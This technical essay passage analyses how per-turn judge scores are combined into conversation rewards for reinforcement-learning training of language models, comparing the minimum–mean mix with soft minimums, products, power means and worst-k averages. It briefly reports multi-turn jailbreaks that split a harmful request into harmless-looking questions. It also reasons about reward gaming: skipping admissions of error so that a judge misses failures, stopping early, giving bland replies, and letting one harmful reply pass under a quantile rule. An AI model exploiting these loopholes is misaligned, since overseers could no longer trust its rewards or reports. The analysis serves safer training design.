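A better reason to give extra weight to the worst turn is that one fault can ruin the rest of the conversation. Suppose that, with probability λ, the worst turn spoils the conversation, making the whole only as good as that turn, and that otherwise the conversation's value is the average of its turns. Its expected value is then λm + (1−λ)r̄, which is the mix.

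The right value of λ, the weight on the minimum, depends on the task. In a proof, one invalid step that the argument relies on leaves the conclusion unsupported, however good the other steps are. If a model reveals someone's password in its third reply, refusing to repeat it in the fourth doesn't make it secret again. In both cases λ should be close to 1. But if a reply contains a clumsy sentence and the next reply clears it up, the user has lost only a few seconds. The average describes that conversation well, so λ should be close to 0.

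Many faults are in between. A wrong dose does no harm if the model corrects it before the user takes the medicine, but it may be disastrous if the correction comes an hour later. The transcript may be the same in both cases. A single λ for all training data is therefore a compromise between tasks and between faults within one conversation.

When one fault spoils the whole conversation, the average becomes more misleading as conversations get longer. *TRACE*, which trains models to stay safe over several turns, shows that if the chance of a first failure is at least p at every turn, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1−p)^T. With p = 2%, this is about 18% for ten turns and 64% for fifty. A model whose replies are safe 98% of the time could therefore still fail at least once in most fifty-turn conversations.

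The mix deducts much less for a second bad turn than for the first, and this reading also explains when that makes sense. A proof with one invalid step is already invalid, so a second invalid step doesn't make it less valid. But leaking the passwords to two accounts is worse than leaking one, so the mix deducts too little for the second leak.

### When no single turn is at fault

Harm can also come from several turns that each look acceptable, because a user can split a harmful request into smaller questions whose answers together provide what the model should have refused. According to *TRACE*, safety-trained models often refuse a harmful request but comply when the same goal is spread over several turns. With the method in that paper, such attacks still succeeded 29% of the time on average, compared with 53% under earlier methods.

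A judge that sees each exchange separately misses this harm, as in the raw-chicken example from the first section, and no aggregator can correct for that. If all ten replies get 0.9, the minimum and the average are both 0.9, so changing λ makes no difference.

A judge that reads the whole history at each turn can give a low score to the reply that completes the harmful answer, even if that reply would be harmless in isolation. The minimum then reflects that low score. *TRACE* also defines the safety of a reply relative to everything before it.

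Reading the history takes more computation. A judge that rereads the whole conversation at every turn has to process 55 exchanges instead of 10 to score a ten-turn conversation, and 1,275 instead of 50 to score a fifty-turn one.

Some harm builds up too gradually for even this judge to assign it to one turn. A chatbot might encourage a lonely user to rely on it a little more with each reply, and the scores could stay fairly high throughout because no reply is much worse than the one before. A developer could ask the judge to score the whole conversation too, and add that score to the list. If it is the lowest, it sets the minimum and receives the extra weight λ.

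## How does the weight change what a model learns?

The worst-turn weight λ determines how much a conversation's reward moves when one score changes. At λ = 0.5, a small change in the lowest of ten scores moves the reward eleven times as much as the same change in any other. GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, so training doesn't correct the worst reply eleven times as strongly.

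### One advantage for ten replies

At λ = 0.5, the four ten-turn conversations in the first section have rewards of 0.45 for A (nine replies at 1, one at 0), 0.8 for B (all at 0.8), 0.6 for C (all at 0.6) and 0.35 for D (half at 0.8, half at 0.2). The average is 0.55, so A's advantage is −0.10 and C's is +0.05. Training therefore makes A's nine perfect replies less likely and C's ten mediocre ones more likely.

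A's advantage in this group is 0.2 − 0.6λ, which is positive when λ is below 1/3 and negative when λ is above it. Raising λ past 1/3 therefore switches training from encouraging all ten of A's replies to discouraging all ten. At every value of λ, the harmful reply gets the same advantage as the other nine.

The same is true of other rewards that merge step scores. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained computer-use agents with a reward that added twice the average step score to a score for the whole trajectory. The resulting advantage is the same for every step, which they call "the weak form of a process reward". Across six settings, agents trained on this reward succeeded on test tasks at a rate 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on a rule-based check of the outcome. The experiment compared judges rather than aggregators, but it shows that a model can learn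 from a reward that doesn't distinguish its steps.

Still, a shared advantage can put much of the blame on the wrong turns. *TRACE* estimates a separate credit for each turn of a web-browsing agent. In one case, the agent had already opened a page with the fees it needed to compare, but it searched the page for the phrase "fees greater than" instead of comparing them. It got no match and answered 0. *TRACE* gave that search a credit of −3.48. A shared advantage would have penalised the useful step of finding the page just as much.

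Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, break a trajectory's advantage into three parts from the point of view of a single turn:

- how good or bad the situation already was before the turn;
- how much the reply improved the expected reward;
- how lucky or unlucky the rest of the trajectory was.

Only the middle part measures the reply's effect. Suppose the average reward is 0.7, but an early mistake has already lowered the expected reward of one conversation to 0.4. A good reply raises it to 0.5, and after some bad luck the final reward is 0.45. The three parts are −0.3, +0.1 and −0.05, which add up to an advantage of −0.25, so training discourages the reply even though it helped.

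After an early failure, a larger λ lowers the highest reward the model can still earn. If one of ten replies scores 0, the reward can't exceed 0.9(1−λ), even if the other nine score 1. At λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.45.

These errors should shrink over many samples, because a good reply also appears in conversations that go well. On average, training reinforces the replies that raise the expected reward, so λ does affect which behaviour the model learns. But the errors may take a long time to average out, because Hu and colleagues sampled only five conversations per prompt, and two ten-turn conversations rarely pass through the same situation.

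### When every conversation contains a failure

Early in training, a model may fail at least once in every conversation. Suppose each reply has a 30% chance of scoring 0, independently of the others. A ten-turn conversation then contains a zero 97% of the time, and all five conversations in a group contain one 87% of the time. If the chance falls to 10% per reply, all five contain a zero in only 12% of groups.

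When every conversation in a group has a minimum of 0, the reward reduces to (1−λ)r̄, so the model learns only from differences in the averages. For example, if five conversations have averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages under the plain average are −0.3, −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.3. These advantages are half as large at λ = 0.5 and a tenth as large at λ = 0.9.

If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, λ cancels. The standard deviation of the rewards is also (1−λ) times that of the averages, so the best conversation gets 0.3(1−λ) / [0.2(1−λ)] = 1.5 for every λ below 1. At λ = 1, all rewards are 0 and there is no update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts whose conversations all get the same reward "zero-variance prompts".

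Hu and colleagues don't divide, so a larger λ shrinks these updates in their setup. It doesn't shrink the penalty in their training objective for drifting from a reference model. At λ = 0.5, halving the advantages shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as doubling the penalty would. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales updates according to their recent size, which can compensate if the updates from all groups shrink equally, but can't restore the balance between groups where all members fail and groups where only some do.

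A high λ therefore slows learning when the model is weakest, unless the algorithm divides by the spread. Some indirect evidence suggests that this phase matters. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between model performance and the share of problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. The correlation doesn't show that these problems held the model back, since a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

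Developers have other ways to handle groups without a signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that replace these groups with newly sampled ones, shift training effort between tasks, or construct an advantage from something other than the reward, such as the model's uncertainty about each token. Including the average in the mix is simpler because the judge has already produced the per-turn scores.

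A drawback of dividing by the spread is that it gives larger advantages to nearly unanimous groups than to evenly split ones, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that it also amplifies noise when the rewards in a group barely differ. In a group of failures with averages between 0.48 and 0.52, division would turn those small differences into full-sized advantages, even if they were only noise.

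### When failures become rare

Later in training, most conversations may be perfect and a few may contain one failure. If scores are either 0 or 1, one failure in ten turns lowers the reward by 0.1 under the average and by 0.55 under the mix at λ = 0.5. In a group with four perfect conversations and one with a single failure, the failed conversation's advantage is −0.08 under the average and −0.44 under the mix. The strongest practical reason to include the minimum is that rare failures have almost no effect on training under the average alone.

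Dividing by the standard deviation removes this benefit too. The failed conversation gets −2 and the perfect ones get +0.5 at every value of λ, because the group contains only two different rewards. *Plan-R1* leaves out the division for a similar reason.

λ matters again when failed conversations differ in how badly they failed. The next group has three perfect conversations, one with a single failure and one with two.

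| Conversation | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Divided advantage, λ = 0 | Divided advantage, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each perfect one | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.06 | +0.23 | +0.75 | +0.82 |
| One failure | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.50 | −1.13 |
| Two failures | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.37 | −1.75 | −1.31 |

Without division, λ = 0.5 makes the penalty for a single failure eight times as large. With division, the penalty only about doubles, and the conversation with two failures gets a smaller penalty than under the plain average. A developer who chooses the mix to penalize rare failures more heavily should therefore avoid the division, as Hu and colleagues did.

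When all the sampled conversations in a group are perfect, their rewards are equal whatever the value of λ, and the model learns nothing from them. If each reply fails 1% of the time, about 60% of groups of five ten-turn conversations contain no failure. In experiments with agents that operate phone apps, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that groups with equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common.

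Larger advantages aren't always better. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes the effect of adding artificial zero-reward samples to a group in which every real answer is correct. Adding more zeros increases the advantage of each correct answer without limit, but the paper reports that this increase doesn't lead to better performance. A λ that makes rare failures more visible may help, but a larger advantage alone doesn't prove that it does.

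### After a failure

Once a turn has scored 0, only the mean can reward the model for doing better. In a ten-turn conversation at λ = 0.5, following that failure with a perfect reply rather than another 0 adds 0.05 to the reward. If every other reply is perfect, the same improvement adds 0.55. After a failure, a perfect reply adds only 0.01 at λ = 0.9 and nothing at λ = 1.

After one reply fails, the later replies together can still change the reward. Suppose the first two replies in a ten-reply conversation are perfect and the third scores 0. At λ = 0.5, the final reward is between 0.10 (if the remaining seven all score 0) and 0.45 (if they are all perfect). Under the plain average, the range would be 0.2 to 0.9, so the mix halves the incentive to recover but doesn't remove it. This is a good reason to keep λ below 1 for conversations, where users benefit when a model corrects a mistake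 and helps them from then on.

All turns in a conversation share one advantage, so corrections get the same penalty as the mistake they fix. For example, in a group with four perfect conversations, a conversation with one failure and a full recovery has an advantage of −0.44. The model learns to recover only when the group also contains conversations that failed and didn't recover. Such groups are probably common early in training and rare later, so the model may stop learning to recover as its failures become rare. This is an inference from the formula that an experiment would have to test.

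Admitting a mistake could also lower the model's reward. If the judge scores only complete transcripts, an apology in turn four may lead it to notice an error in turn three that it would otherwise have missed. The larger λ is, the more the model gains when the judge misses a failure. A judge that scores each turn before seeing the next one avoids this incentive not to admit mistakes.

Hu and colleagues counted a dialogue as failed at the first turn with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. They found that their trained models went more turns before failing than the untrained ones. This measure leaves out later turns, so it can't show whether the model did better after failing. They also report fewer unsafe final turns, but that figure doesn't distinguish dialogues that recovered from those that never failed.

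### A pull towards caution

Giving extra weight to the worst turn should make a model more cautious. Suppose the model can always give a bland reply that scores 0.7, or a more ambitious one that scores 1 with a 90% chance and 0.2 otherwise. The ambitious reply scores 0.92 on average, so it is better in a one-turn conversation at any λ. Over ten turns, the expected minimum of ambitious replies is 0.48, so bland replies earn the higher expected reward once λ exceeds about 0.5. Over fifty turns, that threshold falls to about 0.31.

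Experiments outside language models support the prediction. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, trained agents on the same tasks with different aggregators. In a simulated moon landing, an agent rewarded for the usual discounted sum landed smoothly while saving fuel. An agent rewarded for the minimum descended more cautiously and avoided sudden changes in thrust. The minimum also led to more conservative and consistent behaviour when an agent had to fly through wind to a goal. These experiments used the minimum alone, which should have a stronger effect than mixing it with the mean.

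*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of the lander experiment that is closer to the mix. The objective was the sum of the usual rewards minus a penalty for the highest speed during the flight, so it combined overall performance with the worst moment. Changing the size of the penalty traded landing performance against speed. Agents trained on this objective consistently achieved better trade-offs than agents penalised for speed at every step, so the worst-case term made them more cautious with less loss of landing performance.

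Hu and colleagues' results seem to point the other way for language models. During the reinforcement-learning stage, their smaller model's multi-turn safety rate rose from 41.6% to 55.6%, and its helpfulness rate rose from 57.6% to 70.3%. The larger model also improved on both. But their turn score includes a mark for usefulness, so a bare refusal scores lower and can become the worst turn. Their models learned to refuse the harmful part of a request and offer a safer alternative. They also compared the models with an earlier stage of training, not with models trained at a lower λ, so the results can't show how much caution the minimum added.

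Whether the model learns to give bland replies probably depends more on how the judge scores them than on λ. If a vague answer scores 0.7, the model can avoid low scores by being vague. If it scores 0.3, vagueness offers little protection, because each vague answer lowers both the minimum and the mean.

### Longer conversations score lower

A longer conversation is more likely to contain a failure, so its minimum tends to be lower. If each turn independently has a 95% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the expected mean is 0.95 at any length. The minimum is 1 only if all T turns score 1, which happens with probability 0.95^T. With weight λ on the minimum, the expected reward is therefore λ × 0.95^T + (1−λ) × 0.95.

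| Turns | Chance that every turn is good | Expected reward, λ = 0 | Expected reward, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The model is equally reliable in every row. This illustrates what Tang and colleagues describe as an inconsistency between the expected value of an aggregate and the aggregate of expected values. Each of the ten turns has an expected score of 0.95, so the minimum of the expected scores is 0.95, but the expected minimum is 0.60. A developer who estimates the minimum from each turn's average score will greatly overestimate it.

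If the model can't influence the dialogue's length, the preference for short dialogues affects only comparisons between prompts. In Hu and colleagues' setup, a second model plays the user and adapts prepared prompts, so the trained model has little control over the length. But if an agent decides when to stop, its rollouts from one prompt have different lengths, and training would favour the short ones even if every turn were equally good.

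An agent's incentive to stop or continue depends on its scores so far. After five perfect turns at λ = 0.5, stopping gives a reward of 1, and one more turn lowers the expected reward to 0.97. After four perfect turns and one failure, stopping gives 0.40, and one more turn raises the expected reward to 0.41 because the failure counts for less in the average. The mix therefore gives an agent with a clean record an incentive to stop early, and an agent with a failure an incentive to keep going, possibly with easy turns that add nothing. The incentive to keep going after a failure also exists under the plain average.

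Some implementations add a bias in the opposite direction. They average the update over the tokens of an answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, as *What Broke & Why* notes. Dr. GRPO also corrects this bias.

The simplest remedy for early stopping is to compare only rollouts with the same number of turns. This requires many more rollouts when lengths vary a lot, because each length needs its own group. Subtracting the reward expected at each length requires fewer. With the 95% model, that means subtracting 0.86 from the reward for a five-turn conversation and 0.77 from the reward for a ten-turn one, and updating these values as the model improves.

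Developers can also count missing turns as 0 when an agent stops before finishing a task. If a task needs ten turns and the agent stops after five perfect ones, this reduces the reward from 1 to 0.25, so the agent does better by continuing. The judge must be able to tell whether the task is complete. Otherwise, the rule would punish an agent that finished in five turns and reward it for adding unnecessary ones.

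Sometimes a preference for short conversations is useful. Qian and colleagues deliberately favoured early progress in their trajectory score, and Nägele and colleagues suggest an objective that multiplies the total reward by a factor that falls with every step. With a rule of this kind, the developer can choose how strongly to favour short conversations, whereas in the mix that strength depends on λ.

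### Paying each turn separately

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, one for each step. Researchers call objectives such as the minimum "non-cumulative" because they aren't sums of the original step scores. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, studied one for drug discovery, where the best molecule found matters and the others don't. They maximised the expected highest reward along a trajectory, and derived a version of the Bellman equation for it. (A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation in terms of the next reward and the value of the situation that follows.)

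Nägele and colleagues give a general way to turn such objectives back into sums. The reward at each step is the change in the objective since the previous step. These rewards add up to the final value of the objective, and any standard algorithm can maximise their sum.

The same idea works for the mix. Let m_t be the running minimum, the lowest score up to and including turn t, and set m_0 = 1, the highest possible score. Turn t receives

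p_t = (1−λ)r_t/T + λ(m_t − m_{t−1})

The first term is the turn's share of the average. The second is 0 unless the turn sets a new low, when it is negative. Over the whole conversation, the first terms add up to (1−λ)r̄. The second terms add up to λ(m − 1), because every intermediate minimum is added once and subtracted once. Adding a starting value of λ, which no reply affects, gives λm + (1−λ)r̄ = R.

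Here is a five-turn conversation at λ = 0.5. Its average is 0.7 and its minimum is 0.2, so R = 0.45.

| Turn | Score | Running minimum | Share of the average | Charge for a new low | Payment | Payments from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
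| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The per-turn rewards add up to −0.05, and adding the starting value of 0.5 gives a total of 0.45. If training credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn on, turn 5 is no longer penalized for the bad reply in turn 4. Turn 3 still is, which may be right if it led to that reply and wrong if it didn't. The incentives for caution and early stopping remain because the total reward is unchanged.

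The developer can compute the share r_t/T once a rollout is complete and the final number of turns, T, is known. If rewards have to be given during the conversation, each turn can instead receive the change in the running average, which requires tracking the number of turns and the sum of their scores. In the framework of Tang and colleagues, the mix needs only the lowest score, the sum of the scores and the number of turns.

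The lowest score so far also has to be part of the state, the information on which the model or its value estimate depends. A score of 0.5 leaves the running minimum unchanged if it is already 0.2, but lowers it if it was 0.9. Nägele and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step example in which the agent maximises the expected minimum. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with a 90% chance and −2 otherwise. After a 1, it should gamble, because the certain 0 would lower the minimum, while the gamble will probably keep it at 1. After a −1, it should take the 0, because the gamble can't raise the minimum and might lower it to −2.

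An agent that remembers the first reward gets an expected minimum of −0.15. An earlier method without this memory always takes the certain 0 and gets −0.5. Always gambling is the best fixed choice, but it gives only −0.2. A language model can reread its earlier replies but normally doesn't see the judge's scores for them. A developer can at least give the running minimum of those scores to PPO's value network.

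The rewards given at each turn also have to count equally, no matter when they occur. Many algorithms discount later rewards, and *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when rewards are based on step-by-step changes, discounting stops those changes from cancelling exactly. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the penalty for a first failure in turn ten would be only 39% of the penalty in turn one. The total would no longer equal R, and the order of the scores would matter.

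Turning rewards into advantages requires a fair comparison between replies. Li and colleagues sample several replies from the same point in a trajectory and compare only those, so earlier events can't affect the result. They train the last turn first and work backwards. Their method improved on methods with trajectory-level advantages by 21.5% and on other turn-level methods by 10.8%, but it needs extra rollouts at every turn.

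*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra rollouts by comparing all turns from all sampled trajectories in a single pool, based on the discounted rewards from each turn onward. The trajectories can therefore differ in length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3%, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. Part of that gain may come from another change, which gives partial credit to wrong answers whose code resembles that of correct ones. Pooling would also be less fair with the payments above, because a turn after a failure can lose less than a turn with no earlier failures.

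## Which other rules could replace the mix?

A developer can replace the mix with another aggregator without changing the rest of training. The table shows the results of the main candidates for conversation A (0.7 on all five turns), conversation B (1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2) and a worse version of B with three turns at 0.2.

| Rule | What it computes | A | B | B with three turns at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
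| Mean | sum of the scores divided by T | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Minimum–mean mix, λ = 0.5 | half the minimum plus half the mean | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Soft minimum, logarithmic form, τ = 0.1 | −τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(−r_t/τ) | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Soft minimum, weighted form, τ = 0.1 | average with weights proportional to exp(−r_t/τ) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
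| Product | all scores multiplied together | 0.168 | 0.200 | 0.008 |
| Geometric mean | T-th root of the product | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Harmonic mean | T divided by the sum of 1/r_t | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Worst-two average | mean of the two lowest scores | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Low quantile | second-lowest score | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | highest score | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every rule except the product gives A a reward of 0.7, because all of A's scores are 0.7. The rules give different results for B. The mean, the product, the geometric mean, the low quantile and the maximum all rank B above A.

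### A soft minimum built from logarithms

A soft minimum is a smooth rule that approaches the minimum as a temperature parameter, τ, goes to zero. The logarithmic form is

R = −τ ln[(1/T) Σ exp(−r_t/τ)]

For B at τ = 0.1, each perfect turn contributes exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and the bad turn contributes exp(−2), or about 0.135. The average of the five is 0.027. Its logarithm is −3.61, and multiplying by −0.1 gives 0.36. The exponential lets low scores dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back to the judge's scale.

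Asadi and Littman (2016) call this rule "mellowmax" in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* because changing its sign turns it into a soft maximum. They show that it approaches the mean at one end of its parameter's range and the minimum at the other. A large τ therefore works like a small λ. B ranks above A when τ exceeds about 0.47.

They also derive the rule's gradient, which is how fast the reward changes when one turn's score changes. It equals that turn's share of the sum of exponentials. These shares are weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With the scores 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.2 at τ = 0.1, the worst turn gets 62% of the weight and the second-worst gets 38%. The minimum puts all the weight on the worst turn, and the mix at λ = 0.5 gives these two turns 60% and 10%. If the judge had swapped the two low scores, the mix would have swapped the 60% and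 10% weights, although the two replies are almost equally bad.

However, the soft minimum gives the good turns very small shares. In B at τ = 0.1, each perfect turn has a share of about 0.03%, compared with 10% in the mix at λ = 0.5. Raising τ increases the good turns' shares but weakens the emphasis on the bad one. To control the good turns' shares and the emphasis on the bad turn separately, a developer can replace m in the mix with a soft minimum.

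Engineers also use soft minimums because they are smooth. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) deals with controllers for machines that must satisfy requirements over time, such as always staying inside a safe area. The standard score for an "always" requirement is the minimum over time. This minimum isn't differentiable everywhere, which is a problem for methods that adjust the controls by following the gradient of the score. Algorithms such as GRPO use only the reward's value and don't differentiate it, so smoothness alone is no reason to prefer a soft minimum in language-model training.

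The logarithmic form also depends on conversation length differently from the mix. It can exceed the true minimum by up to τ ln T, which at τ = 0.1 is 0.16 for five turns and 0.39 for fifty. A conversation with one turn at 0.2 and 49 perfect turns therefore gets a reward of 0.59, and with enough additional perfect turns to bring the total to about 157, it overtakes A. Under the mix at λ = 0.5, A stays ahead no matter how many perfect turns the other conversation has.

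Some versions, including Mehdipour and colleagues', use the sum of the exponentials instead of their average, which subtracts τ ln T from every reward. A conversation with five turns that each score 0.7 would then get 0.54, and one with fifty such turns would get 0.31, so the average is better when conversations differ in length.

### A soft minimum that can punish improvement

The weighted form is an ordinary weighted average,

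S = Σ w_t r_t, with w_t proportional to exp(−r_t/τ)

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights with τ = 0.1 to train models on mathematics. At that temperature, the bad turn in B gets 99.9% of the weight, so S is 0.201, which is closer to the true minimum than the value from the logarithmic form.

The problem is that the weights depend on the scores. Raising a score increases what that turn contributes per unit of weight, but it also reduces the turn's weight and shifts the difference to worse turns. To see which effect is larger, write S as N/Z, where N is the sum of r_t exp(−r_t/τ) and Z is the sum of exp(−r_t/τ). If the score of turn i rises slightly,

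- N changes at the rate exp(−r_i/τ)(1 − r_i/τ);
- Z changes at the rate −exp(−r_i/τ)/τ.

The quotient rule then gives the rate of change of S:

w_i [1 − (r_i − S)/τ]

This is negative whenever r_i is greater than S + τ, so raising a score that is already more than τ above the aggregate lowers the aggregate.

In a two-turn conversation at τ = 0.1 where the first reply scores 0, S is 0.027 if the second reply scores 0.1. Raising the second score to 0.3 lowers S to 0.014, and a perfect second reply lowers it to almost 0. S is highest when the second reply scores about 0.13.

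A reward with this property can teach a model to do worse. If the four perfect replies in B drop to 0.3, S rises from 0.20 to 0.26. In a group where every conversation contains a bad turn, training could favour the conversations whose other replies are also bad. The differences in reward are small, but dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation would enlarge them. With the mix and the logarithmic soft minimum, raising a turn's score never lowers the reward.

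When scores are between 0 and 1, setting τ to 1 or more removes the problem, because no score can exceed the aggregate by more than 1. But at τ = 1 the weighted form gives B an aggregate of 0.71, which is higher than A's, so the rule no longer puts much emphasis on the worst turn.

Asadi and Littman found a related defect in the version of this rule that approximates the maximum. When they used it to choose actions in SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, the estimates never became stable in a simple two-state environment. This happened because a change in the rule's inputs can produce a larger change in its output, which would also magnify a judge's errors. The logarithmic form can't magnify changes this way. If no score changes by more than 0.05, the reward doesn't either. The same limit applies to the minimum–mean mix, because both the minimum and the mean have it.

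### Products and power means

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues defined their overall score this way. On that reading, B deserves its higher rank, because its one doubtful step leaves a 20% chance that the solution is right, while A's five moderately doubtful steps leave a 17% chance.

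A judge's score for the quality of a reply usually isn't a probability of this kind. Five replies that each score 0.7 for helpfulness don't make a conversation only 17% as good as a perfect one, even though the product of their scores is about 0.17.

The product also falls with every turn that scores below 1. Ten turns at 0.7 give a product of 0.028. Fifty turns at 0.98 give 0.36, which is less than the 0.44 from five turns at 0.85. An agent that decides when to stop would therefore have a strong incentive to finish early, even when it has no failure to avoid.

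Taking the T-th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes this effect for conversations with constant scores. The root doesn't change how the product ranks two conversations of equal length, so B still ranks above A. The geometric mean also dilutes a single bad turn almost as much as the ordinary mean does. With 49 perfect turns and one at 0.2, it is 0.97.

A score of exactly 0 is an exception because it makes the geometric mean 0 at any length. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, avoid this by adding a small constant, ε, to every score. They use the geometric mean to choose between step-by-step solutions to problems that include an image. They also use it to combine scores for how well each of a solution's claims about the image is supported, because one misread detail can invalidate the reasoning.

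Although ε is a technical safeguard, its size strongly affects the result. Four perfect scores and one 0 give 0.40 if ε is 0.01, but 0.06 if ε is one millionth. A zero also has less effect in a longer list. With nineteen perfect scores and one 0, the result is 0.50 even if ε is one millionth.

The geometric mean belongs to a family known as power means:

R = [(1/T) Σ r_t^p]^(1/p)

Lowering the parameter p makes low scores count more. The rule gives the ordinary mean at p = 1 (0.84 for B), the geometric mean as p approaches 0 (0.72), the harmonic mean at p = −1 (0.56), and the minimum as p goes to −∞ (0.20). A scores higher than B when p is below about −0.16.

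Power means and logarithmic soft minimums rely on different properties of the judge's scale. Doubling every score doubles a power mean, so the ranking of conversations stays the same, but adding 0.1 to every score can change it. With the soft minimum at a fixed τ, doubling can change the ranking but adding a constant can't. A power mean therefore suits a judge whose score ratios are meaningful, so that 0.4 is twice as good as 0.2, while the soft minimum suits one whose score differences are meaningful. Neither change affects rankings under the minimum–mean mix.

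Products and power means with p at or below 0 also need positive scores. Hu and colleagues' scale from −3 to 3 would not work directly because two replies at −3 multiply to +9. The developer would have to convert the scores first, and different conversions can produce different rankings.

### A geometric mean with a pass mark

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with two formulas that also reflect how often, and by how much, a system meets its requirement. If every moment meets the requirement, the score is based on the geometric mean. If any moment fails, only the failures count, and the score is their total shortfall divided by the number of moments. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains that they use a geometric mean because it is sensitive to unevenness, so a high score requires consistently high values.

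A developer could apply this rule to turns by choosing a pass mark, such as 0.5, subtracting it from each score and halving the result. This gives +0.1 for every turn in A. The geometric-mean formula adds 1 to each value, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1, so A's reward is also +0.1. B has one failure, at −0.15, so its reward is −0.15/5 = −0.03. With three turns at 0.2, the reward would be −0.09.

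Under this rule, the reward is positive only if every turn passes, so good turns can never lift a conversation with a failure above one without any. The mix doesn't guarantee this when λ is below 1. After a failure, another failure can still lower the reward, but making an acceptable reply excellent doesn't raise it.

The drawback of this rule is that it depends on the pass mark. If four turns are perfect, the reward is about 0.20 when the fifth scores 0.51 and −0.001 when it scores 0.49. If the judge can't reliably distinguish those two scores, much of the reward will depend on chance.

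### Averaging the worst few turns

A developer can average the k lowest scores instead of using only the lowest. This average is the minimum when k = 1 and the mean when k = T. In finance, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). Averaging the worst two of five turns gives the CVaR at 40%. The fraction doesn't have to cover a whole number of turns. The worst 30% of five turns is one and a half turns, which for B gives (0.2 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.47.

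The average of the k lowest scores is also the lowest weighted average an opponent could produce by choosing how much weight each turn gets, if no turn can get more than 1/k of the total.

The main advantage of averaging the k lowest scores over taking the minimum is that a single judging error changes the result less. If the judge mistakenly gives 0 to one of ten perfect replies, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the average of the two lowest scores falls only to 0.5. In general, when scores range from 0 to 1, an error on one turn can change the average of the k lowest by at most 1/k.

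Small random errors in the judge's scores matter too. Suppose five replies all deserve 0.7, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The minimum then averages 0.58, because it tends to come from the reply with the most unfavourable error, and its standard deviation is 0.067. The average of the worst two scores is 0.62 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.055. The plain mean averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

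Choosing k as a fraction of T also makes conversations of different lengths easier to compare. In the same example, the minimum averages about 0.55 for ten turns and 0.48 for fifty. The average of the worst tenth is also about 0.55 for ten turns, since a tenth of ten turns is one turn, but it falls only to about 0.53 for fifty. But a single real failure counts for less in a long conversation. If one of fifty replies scores 0 and the others are perfect, the worst tenth averages 0.8.

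*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) rates a chain of reasoning by measuring the model's confidence in overlapping stretches of text and averaging the lowest 10% of these values. Using only the lowest value is a special case of this method. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that as the stretches got longer, the score's ability to separate correct from incorrect reasoning first decreased and then increased.

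A conversation divides naturally into replies, but a chain of reasoning can usually be split into steps in several ways. If someone splits B's bad turn into two steps that each score 0.2, the worst-two average falls from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the text is the same, while the minimum stays at 0.2.

A low quantile is even less sensitive to isolated bad scores. Using the second-lowest score gives B a perfect 1, so a judge's single mistake can't lower the reward of an otherwise perfect conversation. But a single real failure can't lower it either, and a model could learn that one harmful reply per conversation doesn't reduce its reward. This defeats the purpose of looking at low scores when the harms are rare and serious.

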